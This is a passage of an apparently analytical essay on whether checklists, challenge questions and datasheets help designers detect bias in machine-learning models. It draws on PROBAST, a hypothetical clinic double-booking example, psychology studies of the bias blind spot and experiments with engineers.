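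Reviewers use PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool, to judge published studies of medical models. "Bias" here mainly means statistical bias, such as a flaw in a study that makes a model look more accurate than it is. *The impact of machine learning in predicting risk of violence*, a review that used the tool, describes 20 "signalling questions" in four domains. They cover how the researchers chose participants, how they defined and measured the predictors (the model's features), how and when they determined the outcome, and how they analysed the data. Reviewers answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", with "probably" in between, and then rate the risk of bias in each domain.

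PROBAST+AI, an updated version of PROBAST, has 34 signalling questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* reports that the update adds criteria for algorithmic bias and for how well the data represent patients. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, object that PROBAST+AI offers only general advice on comparing groups and doesn't specify what to measure.

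### Six kinds of question

Sorting the questions by the work they require gives six kinds, and each kind suits different sources of bias.

| Kind | Typical question | Bias it can reach | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Could this be biased? | Any source the designer already knows about | Sources that have never occurred to the designer |
| Disclosure | Who is missing from the data? | Representation bias and selection bias | Historical bias and label-choice bias, which complete records can contain |
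| Specification | What would the ideal target be? | Label-choice bias and, if the team asks what the world should look like, historical bias | Learning bias and a shortage of records about a group |
| Measurement | What is the error rate in each group? | Representation, aggregation and learning bias | Label-choice bias, unless the team tests against the ideal target |
| Reversal | What would show this choice to be wrong? | Evaluation bias and deployment bias | Harms that the team would not count as a failure |
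| Authority | Who can stop the project? | None directly | All of them, until someone reports a problem |

Datasheets contains mostly disclosure questions, while the Playbook relies on questions about specification and measurement. Microsoft's checklist includes every kind of question except a direct reversal question, although setting an acceptable deviation in advance partly serves the same purpose.

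Measurement questions depend on a good specification, as the hospital algorithm showed. The team also has to choose which groups to compare. In a teaching example from Leslie and colleagues, developers of a model that diagnoses skin conditions confirm that it works equally well for every ethnic group. But the model still misses more disease in patients with darker skin, even among Black patients. The developers find the problem only after clinicians report misdiagnoses, and they then compare patients by skin type instead.

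Reversal questions can expose a bad test because the team has to say what result would change its mind. The call-centre company, for example, might say it would change its mind if the people it rejected did well elsewhere. It would then realise that its own files contain nothing about those people.

Authority questions influence whether a discovery of bias leads to a change, though they don't detect bias themselves. The existing guides only partly answer them. Microsoft's checklist tells teams to establish a process for deciding when to shut a system down, but doesn't specify who should decide. The Playbook recommends a senior "steward" whose team has four permanent duties: responding to concerns, checking documentation, updating the inventory and starting audits. It says elsewhere that an organisation can suspend a biased algorithm, but doesn't include suspension among the team's duties.

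### A clinic that double-books its patients

Suppose a clinic loses time to missed appointments. It trains a model on three years of records, including each patient's past absences, to predict who will miss the next appointment. When the predicted chance is high, the clinic books a second patient from the waiting list into the same slot. The second patient always comes. If the first one comes too, the doctor splits the time between them.

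Many patients in group B depend on an unreliable bus. Each group has 1,000 appointments a month, and the model estimates each appointment's chance of being missed at either 10% or 40%. The clinic double-books those at 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, among those scored 10% | 90 of 900 | 50 of 500 |
| Missed, among those scored 40% | 40 of 100 | 200 of 500 |
| Patients who came | 870 | 750 |
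| Patients who came but had to share their slot | 60 (7%) | 300 (40%) |

Although the predictions are exactly right for both groups, a patient from group B who keeps an appointment is almost six times as likely to lose half of that appointment as one from the other group.

Suppose the bus caused 30 of group A's 130 missed appointments and 150 of group B's 250. Without the bus problem, each group would have missed 100. A shuttle could have prevented up to 180 empty slots without anyone sharing a slot, while double-booking filled 240. That makes it hard to argue that the clinic's purpose justifies the whole burden on group B. But the clinic doesn't record why patients miss appointments, so its staff know none of this when they answer the six kinds of question.

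| Question | A truthful answer that hides the harm | A truthful answer that helps to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder: Could the model be biased? | "Possibly, so we left out race and address." | "Yes, if some patients find it harder to get here." |
| Disclosure: Who is missing from the data? | "Nobody. We have every appointment." | "No patients, but we don't know why people missed appointments." |
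| Specification: What would the ideal target be? | "Whether the slot will be empty." | "Whether the patient will choose not to come." |
| Measurement: What is the error rate in each group? | "At each score, both groups miss appointments equally often." | "Of the patients who came, we wrongly expected 7% of group A and 40% of group B to be likely absentees." |
| Reversal: What would show that double-booking is wrong? | "The predictions becoming less accurate." | "Most of the double-booked patients turning up." |
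| Authority: Who can stop it? | "The practice manager, at any time." | None, although "nobody" would reveal a different problem. |

The reminder works only if someone already suspects that getting to the clinic is a problem. The usual disclosure question also fails, because the records are complete. The datasheet's question about missing information is better, but only for someone who thinks the records should include the reason for an absence.

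Obermeyer and colleagues include models of this type among their examples, with voluntary absence as the ideal target and any absence as the actual one. They rate the risk of bias as high because barriers to attending are unequal. A manager who only wants to fill slots could reasonably disagree, since an empty slot wastes the doctor's time whatever the reason. For that manager the two targets are the same, so asking the specification question reveals nothing. How the clinic uses the score also matters. If it offered a shuttle to everyone scored at 40%, any absence would be a sensible target, and most of the help would go to group B under the same predictions.

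Both answers to the measurement question are correct. The groups miss appointments at different rates (13% and 25%), so by Chouldechova's identity, equally reliable scores have unequal error rates. The clinic would do better to ask, "Of the patients who keep their appointments, what share of each group has to split one?", because a truthful answer would expose the gap.

The reversal question would also have worked if the team had committed to the stricter answer. Of the 600 double-booked patients, 360 turned up, so double-booking would have failed the team's own test in the first month. The team would then have needed a breakdown by group to learn that 300 of the 360 were from group B.

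### Would two reviewers give the same answers?

Even a well-chosen question is a poor test if different raters answer it differently. Much of the available evidence on rater agreement concerns PROBAST. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, six people independently rated 42 studies of skin cancer prediction models. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called AC1, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

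For the first 20 studies, the raters had only the published instructions, and agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.54 depending on the domain. After tailored training, they rated the other 22 studies, and agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.78. Agreement on the overall rating rose by 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.63). Training may not explain the whole increase, because the raters had also had practice by then and the second batch may have been easier to rate.

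PROBAST's scoring rule can magnify disagreement. The worst domain determines the overall rating, so two reviewers who differ on one domain may give the whole study opposite ratings. *Using the Prediction Model Risk of Bias Assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, which appears to describe the same melanoma project, reports that the six reviewers needed ten meetings to settle their differences.

Some reviewers agree more closely. In *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment*, two reviewers assessed 19 studies and reached 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. *Critical appraisal of machine learning prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* reports training raters in weekly meetings for six months because of concern about low agreement. A product team that downloads a checklist is unlikely to do that much training.

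The percentage of matching scores can overstate how well reviewers agree on a checklist question. Altamirano and colleagues drew on Microsoft's checklist, PROBAST and a tool for judging clinical trials to write ten questions about algorithmic bias. Two reviewers applied them to 35 Dutch public-health studies, scoring each answer from 0 (absent) to 3 (extensive). Their scores matched 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the question. Agreement was highest on whether a study discussed bias in terms of fairness. But the published scores imply that the reviewers never agreed that a study had done this, because both gave 0 to the same 31 studies, and one gave 0 and the other 1 to each of the remaining four. If they had given out the same few 1s at random, their scores would have matched about as often.

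Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the answers are for. When Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) tried out a checklist in eleven training sessions for *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, they noticed that lawyers quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while engineers often began with technical robustness and safety. Such differences help if the aim is to find problems. Two reviewers who each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a problem have a 75% chance of finding it between them. But if the answers decide whether a system may launch, these differences make the result depend on who did the review.

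### Can a fixed list fit every project?

Critics of checklists argue that no fixed set of questions can anticipate the circumstances of every project. Prégent and Grinbaum cite the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, who argued in 2019 that the meaning of an ethical requirement depends on its context. The clinic is an example, because a general checklist is unlikely to mention buses. Prégent and Grinbaum also cite the worry that people who complete a list will assume they have met the requirement.

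Prégent and Grinbaum reply that their list is "deliberately non-exhaustive". It is meant to help users decide "where to begin", and they should adapt it and add their own questions. Madaio and colleagues likewise describe Microsoft's checklist as a starting point. In the training sessions, small groups discuss a realistic case, pick out the most serious issues and choose no more than eight remedies. Facilitators challenge their reasoning, for example with a reversal question about what would make them change their judgement.

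The sessions offer some support for using a list this way. Technical experts sometimes focused on one prominent problem and neglected the rest, and a facilitator can easily widen the discussion with a list that covers seven broad requirements. However, Prégent and Grinbaum only observed informally and did not measure what participants learned, so the sessions can't show that the list helped groups find more problems.

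Treating the list as only a starting point also leaves the hardest part to the team, because someone still has to think of the bus, and designers who drive to work may not. Microsoft's checklist partly addresses this by telling teams to consult the people a system will affect, who at the clinic would include the bus passengers. But it also lets teams remove questions that don't seem to apply, and a team that has never thought about transport might, in good faith, remove the question that would have raised it. If teams recorded each question they deleted and why, an outsider could at least challenge the decision.

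## Why would a question change what a designer sees?

The clinic's designers could study every appointment in their records without thinking of the bus. A challenge question helps if it directs their attention to something they would otherwise overlook, and psychologists have tested several ways of doing this. Most of their participants were students, doctors or engineers rather than people who build machine-learning systems, so applying the findings to model design requires some argument. Separate experiments have studied people who build these systems.

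### The bias blind spot

Kahneman and colleagues based their twelve questions on the claim that people can spot errors in other people's judgement but rarely in their own. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight cognitive biases to 24 Stanford students, including the habit of taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

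Stanford students might think themselves cleverer than the average American, so a second survey asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight cognitive biases. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, though that difference could have been chance. If vanity alone explained the blind spot, they should have rated themselves better on these too. Pronin and colleagues argue that people notice themselves putting off an essay, or at least notice afterwards, but don't notice a cognitive bias while it is affecting them.

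Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the work in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*. They ran three experiments with 969 people and published their plans in advance. The blind spot was one standard deviation wide (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), which is large for a psychological effect. Unlike the original students, these participants also rated themselves better than others on ordinary shortcomings, by 0.34 standard deviations. So vanity probably explains part of the blind spot, but the gap was clearly wider for cognitive biases.

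The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015) describes a survey in which only one of 661 participants said they were more biased than average. Carey Morewedge, who co-wrote the study, reported that susceptibility to this blind spot was unrelated to intelligence or self-esteem.

Warning people about a bias doesn't do much either. In a follow-up study, Pronin and colleagues asked people to rate their own personalities, then told them that most people rate themselves too favourably. A large majority of those who had rated themselves too favourably insisted that their ratings were accurate or even too modest. This is a problem for the Alan Turing Institute's self-assessment, because each member of a team could read its list of biases carefully and sincerely conclude that none applied to them, even though colleagues might recognise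 one another's biases.

Practice with feedback may work better than a warning. *Validation of a checklist-style intervention for mitigation of availability bias* (Schauer, Afolabi and Fu, 2025) describes a video game in which players search for a missing neighbour and then learn how biased their decisions were. The game reduced three cognitive biases, including the bias blind spot, for at least two months. But other training, aimed at different biases, did not significantly improve people's decisions.

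### Judging the output instead of oneself

People use different evidence to judge themselves than to judge others. Morewedge gives the example of someone who has invited only men to speak at an event. The organiser remembers never thinking about gender and concludes that it played no part. An audience member can't see the organiser's thoughts and sees only that all the speakers are men.

People can inspect an algorithm's decisions in the same way. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, testing whether people would recognise their own social biases more readily if they believed an algorithm had made the decisions. In the first, participants saw Airbnb listings with a star rating and a host's name that suggested the host was Black or white, and rated how likely they were to rent each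 one. The researchers then told them about research showing how a host's race can affect such ratings, showed them a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was, from 1 to 7, that this bias had influenced those ratings.

Some participants saw their own ratings under their own name. Others saw their own ratings but believed an algorithm or another person had made them, and another group saw the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their choices. People saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in ratings they knew were their own, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in another person's. The pattern was the same when the researchers used photographs of drivers to test for age, gender and attractiveness.

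In the Boston University article *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge adds that the pattern held even when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgement of someone else who saw the same ratings. That makes it less likely that people recognised their own bias but were too embarrassed to admit it. The pattern also held among people who belonged to the disadvantaged group. But participants were as willing to see respectable influences, such as star ratings, in their own choices as in an algorithm's.

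In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they attributed the ratings to an algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased. The experiments therefore cover whether people notice bias, whether they correct it and whether bias then falls, although they measured that fall in a set of ratings, not in the decisions of a working model. The researchers also named the bias before asking anyone to look for it. The experiments therefore support asking a specific question, such as whether a host's race affected the ratings, but provide little evidence about whether anyone would have thought of race unprompted.

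For a design team, this suggests asking what the system or its users did instead of what people intended. If the call-centre company asks a recruiter whether sex influences her choices, she will search her memory and probably find nothing. The company could instead show her that she invited half of the men and 35% of the women, and ask her to explain the difference.

She could hardly have noticed it on her own. If she reviews ten men and ten women and invites them at those rates, she will still invite at least as many women as men about a third of the time, by chance. With 200 of each, that would happen less than once in 500. Morewedge makes the same point about hiring decisions in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*.

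There are two reasons for caution. First, participants scored identical ratings differently depending on who had supposedly made them, so greater suspicion does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, and a team could see bias in a model that has none. Second, the algorithms had learned from the participants' choices, but the participants had not built them. A designer who has spent six months on a model may defend it as she would her own judgement. If so, it would be better to show the results to a colleague who had no part in the work.

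People also need a summary of an algorithm's outputs to see patterns in them. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reports an experiment on advice from automated hiring systems in which 130 people worked with a biased algorithm. Only 54 of them noticed the bias. As a group, the 130 still rated the algorithm as less fair and less objective than participants rated an unbiased one. Some may have sensed that something was wrong without identifying it, and a breakdown of the outputs by group would have shown them the bias.

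### Considering the opposite

A reviewer can ask designers to be fair or give them a different way to think. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) treats these as separate approaches, one changing people's ability or motivation to resist bias and the other changing how they process information. It also describes a third approach, structuring the judgement so that a less biased decision comes naturally. For example, orchestras hired more women after they put candidates behind a screen at auditions.

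*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared the first two approaches in two experiments. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on whether it deters murder. People in this situation tend to find flaws in whichever study contradicts them. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction corrected people's judgements more than the first. The other experiment, about how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result.

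The technique also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Experts who first listed reasons the number might be wrong were less influenced by it. This works because seeing the number makes people think of facts that support it, and looking for counter-arguments reminds them of some facts that don't.

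This technique is among the easiest to transfer to model design because it needs no feedback and designers constantly evaluate evidence about their own work. Suppose a test that merges all minority groups into one shows no gap between them and the majority. A reviewer could ask, "If this test had shown a large gap, would you have accepted it, or would you have said that merging the groups made it meaningless?" If the team would have rejected a large gap for that reason, it has no good reason to trust the finding of no gap.

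But the technique can only help people recall what they already know. Mussweiler's experts knew the relevant facts and needed a reason to use them, whereas the clinic's designers might know nothing about the bus.

### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed badly, and everyone writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He wrote there that a 1989 experiment had found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Consultants and managers have repeated the figure since.

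*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) reports an experiment in which people explained imaginary events and the researchers counted their reasons. Because the events were imaginary, the researchers could not check whether the reasons were correct. They varied separately whether the event was in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain. People gave more reasons when the outcome was certain, but looking back from the future made little difference on its own. A reviewer could therefore say "this model will disadvantage older applicants, so explain how" without asking the designer to imagine looking back from next year.

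A team that lists 30% more possible causes of failure, 13 instead of ten, could find that all three extra ones concern server crashes. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested a different benefit, the effect on people's confidence in a plan. A premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic more than other methods did, such as listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages. That would help an overconfident team, but people can also lose confidence in a good plan.

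A premortem also depends on what the team counts as failure. If the call-centre company's designers were told only that the hiring model "failed", they would probably think of missed deadlines and angry managers. If the reviewer tells them that it rejected most of the good applicants over 50, they have to look for a cause, perhaps the shortage of older employees in the training data. But someone has to think of older applicants before describing the failure that way, so the designers are doing only part of the search for bias.

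### Playing the dissenter

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan whether or not she believes the arguments. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of this role with a person who sincerely disagreed. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking in the rest of the group than any of the devil's advocates did.

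One likely reason is that colleagues can dismiss an objection if they know the speaker is only doing a job. They could dismiss a challenge question that a reviewer reads from a form for the same reason. The question would be more persuasive from someone who really doubts the design. An organisation can't order anyone to have doubts, but it can look for people who already have them, such as the analyst who wanted a different target variable, and ask them to raise the question. The experiment used small discussion groups in a laboratory and measured how people thought, so it doesn't establish that sincere dissent leads to better products.

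### Checklists in medicine

Medicine has the longest record of testing checklists on outcomes that matter. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team checks some before anaesthesia, others before the first incision, and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the instrument count.

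*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) followed patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same comparison at 101 hospitals, all of which the province had pressed to adopt a checklist.

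| | Eight hospitals: before | Eight hospitals: after | Ontario: before | Ontario: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the sample was large enough to be informative. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so Ontario may have had a modest benefit, but almost certainly not the near-halving found in the first study.

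Several things could explain the difference. The eight hospitals had higher death rates to begin with, and they had volunteered for a study whose researchers helped them introduce the checklist. Neither study had a control group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals may have contributed. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but those reports don't show whether surgical teams stopped to talk or just ticked the boxes. A company that requires a fairness checklist for every model would have the same difficulty interpreting its compliance figures.

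Surgical checklists also have two advantages that a model's designers often lack. Most items are steps doctors already know are worthwhile, so the checklist only has to stop people forgetting them. Feedback is also quick, since a missing sponge shows up in the count before the surgeon closes the wound, and an infection usually appears within weeks. Comparing error rates between groups before launch is similar, because the team knows how to do it and gets the answer the same day. Choosing the ideal target lacks these advantages, and health systems used cost to predict need for years without any obvious sign that something was wrong.

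Diagnosis is closer to design because the doctor has to work out what is wrong, and here the content of the checklist seems to matter. Schauer and colleagues describe a task-specific checklist for reading electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. It reduced errors without making the task feel harder, although decisions took longer. Another task-specific checklist improved diagnoses from heart examinations, but only when its users could go back and check.

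By contrast, a trial with 76 doctors tested a general tool that prompted them to slow down and question their first diagnosis. The tool had no significant effect on the number of errors, although some of the doctors said in interviews that it had helped them "slow down and avoid bias".

Three trials are too few to settle whether specific checklists are better than general ones, but the pattern fits the other evidence. "Could you be wrong?" gives a doctor no new information, while an item about one part of the trace makes her look at it again. A designer would similarly need access to the records when she answers, since a question about missing groups is of little use if nobody in the meeting can open the data.

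### A checklist for professional designers

Schauer and colleagues also ran their own experiment on availability bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on whatever comes to mind most easily. A designer with this bias might assume that customers resemble her. The participants were 30 engineers and designers, most of them men, at an American kitchen-appliance company. They had seven minutes to list ideas for a smart grill and a smart laundry machine, then sketched both and answered questions about who would buy them.

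They next spent seven minutes on a checklist of ten questions, adapted from several fields and partly from Kahneman and colleagues' article. One question was, "Are there any people who are unlikely to benefit from this design?" Then they repeated the whole exercise.

| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per person, grill | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Ideas per person, laundry machine | 5.3 | 4.9 |
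| Sketches that included a user | 6 of 48 | 10 of 46 |
| Mentions of wealthy or luxury users | 20 | 14 |
| Mentions of "tech-savvy" users | 16 | 10 |
| Correlation between enjoying laundry and expecting the machine to sell | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Correlation between being in the market for the laundry machine and thinking that market large | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The number of ideas and the share of sketches with a user did not change significantly. Schauer and colleagues rely most on the correlation between enjoying laundry and expecting the machine to sell, which was statistically significant before the checklist (p = 0.042) but not afterwards. They conclude that the checklist removed this sign of availability bias. The evidence is weak, because with 30 people a correlation can easily drop from 0.35 to 0.15 by chance, and the researchers tested many correlations. The last correlation in the table remained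 significant after the checklist. People who felt they were in the market for the machine were more likely to expect it to succeed commercially, which by the same reasoning would be a sign of availability bias.

The participants' descriptions of users are more encouraging. They mentioned wealthy and technically skilled customers less often, and in written comments 13 of 24 people said the checklist had made them think more about users. But some participants switched to saying the product was for "everyone", which can mean that a designer is picturing an average person rather than anyone in particular. No comparison group repeated the exercise without the checklist, and people wrote shorter answers in the second round, so tiredness may explain some of the drop in mentions of wealthy customers.

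More than 70% of participants found the checklist helpful for reflecting on their first designs but, as with the doctors, the measured results were much less favourable. The experiment is closer to model design than surgery is, because the participants were professionals inventing something new, without a list of correct steps or any feedback. Its results suggest that seven minutes of general questions may broaden a designer's picture of the user without changing the design much.

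GenderMag is a method for finding gender bias in software. Developers work through a program from the perspective of a detailed fictional user and look for places where that user would have trouble. In tests, according to Schauer and colleagues, it has helped people identify such problems. In one case, a redesign based on the method closed the gap between women's and men's success in using the software, and men's success rate rose too. The description of the user can also fill some gaps in what the developers know.

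A clinic could do the same with a fictional patient who has no car, provided that the writer has talked to such patients. The clinic would find it harder than software developers do to know whether the exercise had worked. Developers can watch people use a redesigned program and see within minutes who gets stuck, but the call-centre company would have to hire some of the applicants its model rejects and wait a year for their ratings.

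## Do questions and checklists help designers find bias?

Experiments with people who build software suggest that questions and documents can help designers notice problems, but there is much less evidence that they make models fairer. Only one of the experiments below measured bias in finished models, and in that one a simple reminder did little to reduce it.

### What 400 engineers built

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine-learning engineers build models that predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then used the model to score 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers had those people's real results from an international survey of adult skills, so they could measure every error against an objective test, whereas the call-centre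 company has only its managers' opinions. They also had the models score candidates who were identical except for their gender.

Most of the engineers were students in a machine-learning course at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework. The typical student had about eight months of work experience, though 31% had been software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers with an average of nearly four years of work experience, then randomly divided all the engineers into four groups.

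| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skewed | None |
| 2 | Representative | None |
| 3 | Skewed | A non-technical reminder about algorithmic bias |
| 4 | Skewed | The same reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for skewed samples |

The skewed data had a selection bias against women because the people in it fitted the stereotype about who is good at mathematics. The first group shows what engineers do with such data when nobody mentions the bias.

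Engineers who received representative data built less biased models, and Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with representative data spent more hours on their models and responded more strongly when the researchers offered larger rewards for accuracy. The researchers explain that an hour of work achieves more when the data are good. This also means that a company can't expect much from offering bonuses to a team with poor data.

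### Why a reminder can improve accuracy and leave the bias

The reminder made the models more accurate, but mostly by reducing the variance of the predictions rather than their bias. Accuracy and bias can come apart in this way because the average squared error has two parts. Let *e* be the difference between a person's predicted and actual score. Within any group of people,

$$E[e^2] = (E[e])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

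The first part is the square of the average error, and the second, the variance, measures how widely the errors scatter around that average.

Suppose a model rates men correctly on average but underrates women by an average of 10 points. The errors for women have a standard deviation of 12 points, so their average squared error is 100 + 144 = 244. After a reminder, the engineer works more carefully and reduces the standard deviation to 9. The average squared error falls to 100 + 81 = 181, about a quarter less, and a manager who tracked only overall accuracy would think that the reminder had worked. But the model still underrates women by 10 points on average, so an employer who used it would still put them at a disadvantage.

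The experiment may understate how much reminders can help, because its engineers had to work with the records they received. A real team told that "this data may be biased" can collect different records. Representative data helped a lot in the experiment, so a question that led a team to get such data could help far more than the reminder did. The reminder was also vague. A reviewer might instead ask, "How did these particular women come to be in the data?" That question points to the fault, and the team can answer it by checking how the sample was drawn. Cowgill and colleagues didn't test a question of that kind.

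The test was easy in another respect. The researchers graded the models on a representative sample, so any engineer who corrected for the missing women would score higher. The call-centre company tests its model on past employees chosen by the same recruiters, so correcting for the recruiters' choices might lower the measured accuracy.

### Advice that most engineers did not follow

The fourth group received the reminder and a paper on correction methods, such as giving more weight to the kinds of people the sample lacked. Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most of the group didn't follow its advice. The group as a whole built worse models than the engineers who received only the reminder.

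The result for engineers who understood the paper may not be due to its advice. The researchers randomly assigned who received the advice, but not who understood it, and the engineers who understood it were probably better at this sort of work to begin with. Some might have built less biased models without it. Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem, and that result counted against the advice.

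In their registered plan for *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) wrote that programmers might not understand the new techniques, might ignore them or might apply them incorrectly. They suggested that standard methods could achieve a lot and that companies might do better to collect good data. They registered the plan before data collection was complete, which makes this explanation more convincing than one offered only afterwards. They had also hoped to recruit 200 professional developers, but 60 freelancers took part, so the results are more informative about students than about experienced staff.

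This is an argument against checklist items such as "apply an appropriate bias-correction method", because an engineer who doesn't know how to do that may make the model worse by trying. It would be safer to ask how the sample was drawn and bring in a specialist if the answer is worrying.

### Does it matter who writes the code?

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women or members of ethnic minorities wrote less biased code. The same was true of engineers with low scores on an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links men with careers. Prejudiced programmers may therefore not be the main source of biased models, and hiring different programmers may not reduce the bias.

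The finding is better supported for sex than for race. Women made up 29% of the engineers, but only about 5%, or around 20 people spread over four groups, were Black or Latino. The bias in this task was also against women, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether engineers from other demographic groups are quicker to recognise bias against their own group.

Engineers of the same sex did tend to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. The reason is arithmetic. If two models' errors each have variance *σ*² and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

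$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two models' predictions cuts the variance of their errors by 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and by 40% if the correlation is 0.2. But if both models underrate women by 10 points, so does their average. A mixed team can therefore be more accurate without being fairer, unless its members also discuss their work and correct one another. The engineers in this experiment didn't do that because each built a model alone.

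Programmers may differ more in what they intend to do about bias than in what they produce. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, study how programmers' attitudes to social responsibility and social dominance relate to their intention to correct bias. Intentions are easier to measure than finished models, but the fourth group in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment shows that what programmers intend and what they produce can differ widely.

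### What engineers noticed in a set of photographs

Cowgill and colleagues' models show how much bias remained, but not what the engineers were thinking. For *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) watched 23 machine-learning engineers at work and recorded what they said. They had 3.5 years' experience on average, and about a third were students.

Boyd told the engineers that a national chain of jewellery shops wanted to detect faces in its security footage, then recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. They had about 25 minutes to look through 171 photographs of faces, decide whether and how to use them, and make a plan, all while thinking aloud. Boyd had deliberately chosen an unbalanced set. About 71% of the photographs appeared to show men, and 89% appeared to show white people.

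Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly male and white, and the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to their use. Boyd didn't mention ethics during the task. Afterwards she interviewed each engineer, starting with neutral questions about the plan and its limits and ending by asking directly whether there were any ethical or legal issues.

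| When the engineer first named an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, during the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| Only after the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The datasheet seems to have helped, since 64% of the people who had one named an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those who didn't. But the groups were small, and a gap at least this large would appear about 22% of the time even if datasheets made no difference (Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 64% and 33%, the study would have needed about 40 people in each group to have a good chance of confirming the difference.

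These figures cover any ethical issue, including privacy. Five engineers with a datasheet and four without one specifically raised biased training data unprompted. A study would need roughly 250 people in each group to reliably detect a difference this small. This is a weak result for the datasheet, given that it stated outright that the source was mostly white and male.

Boyd also noted what was on each engineer's screen when they recognized an issue. Of the seven who had a datasheet and spoke up unprompted, only four were reading it when they did. Two of those four raised privacy and two raised bias. The other three were looking at the photographs or the task description, much like the four in the group without a datasheet. One engineer never opened the datasheet and was the only participant who never named an issue.

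The four may have responded to the information in the datasheet rather than to its questions. One became concerned about privacy on reading that the people pictured might not have consented, but might have reacted the same way to that fact in a plain paragraph. Another reaction suggests that the questions had some effect of their own. An engineer who was reading the document in order, and jokingly dismissing much of it as irrelevant, reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The answer was "no", and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." A paragraph of facts about the dataset would probably not have mentioned that nobody had done this analysis.

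Boyd's experiment tested what happens when engineers read a completed datasheet. Gebru and colleagues also hoped that writing a datasheet would make a dataset's creators think harder, but Boyd's participants didn't write one. Boyd also filled in the datasheet frankly, whereas a company that sells data has a reason to understate the data's faults.

### The interview as an accidental test

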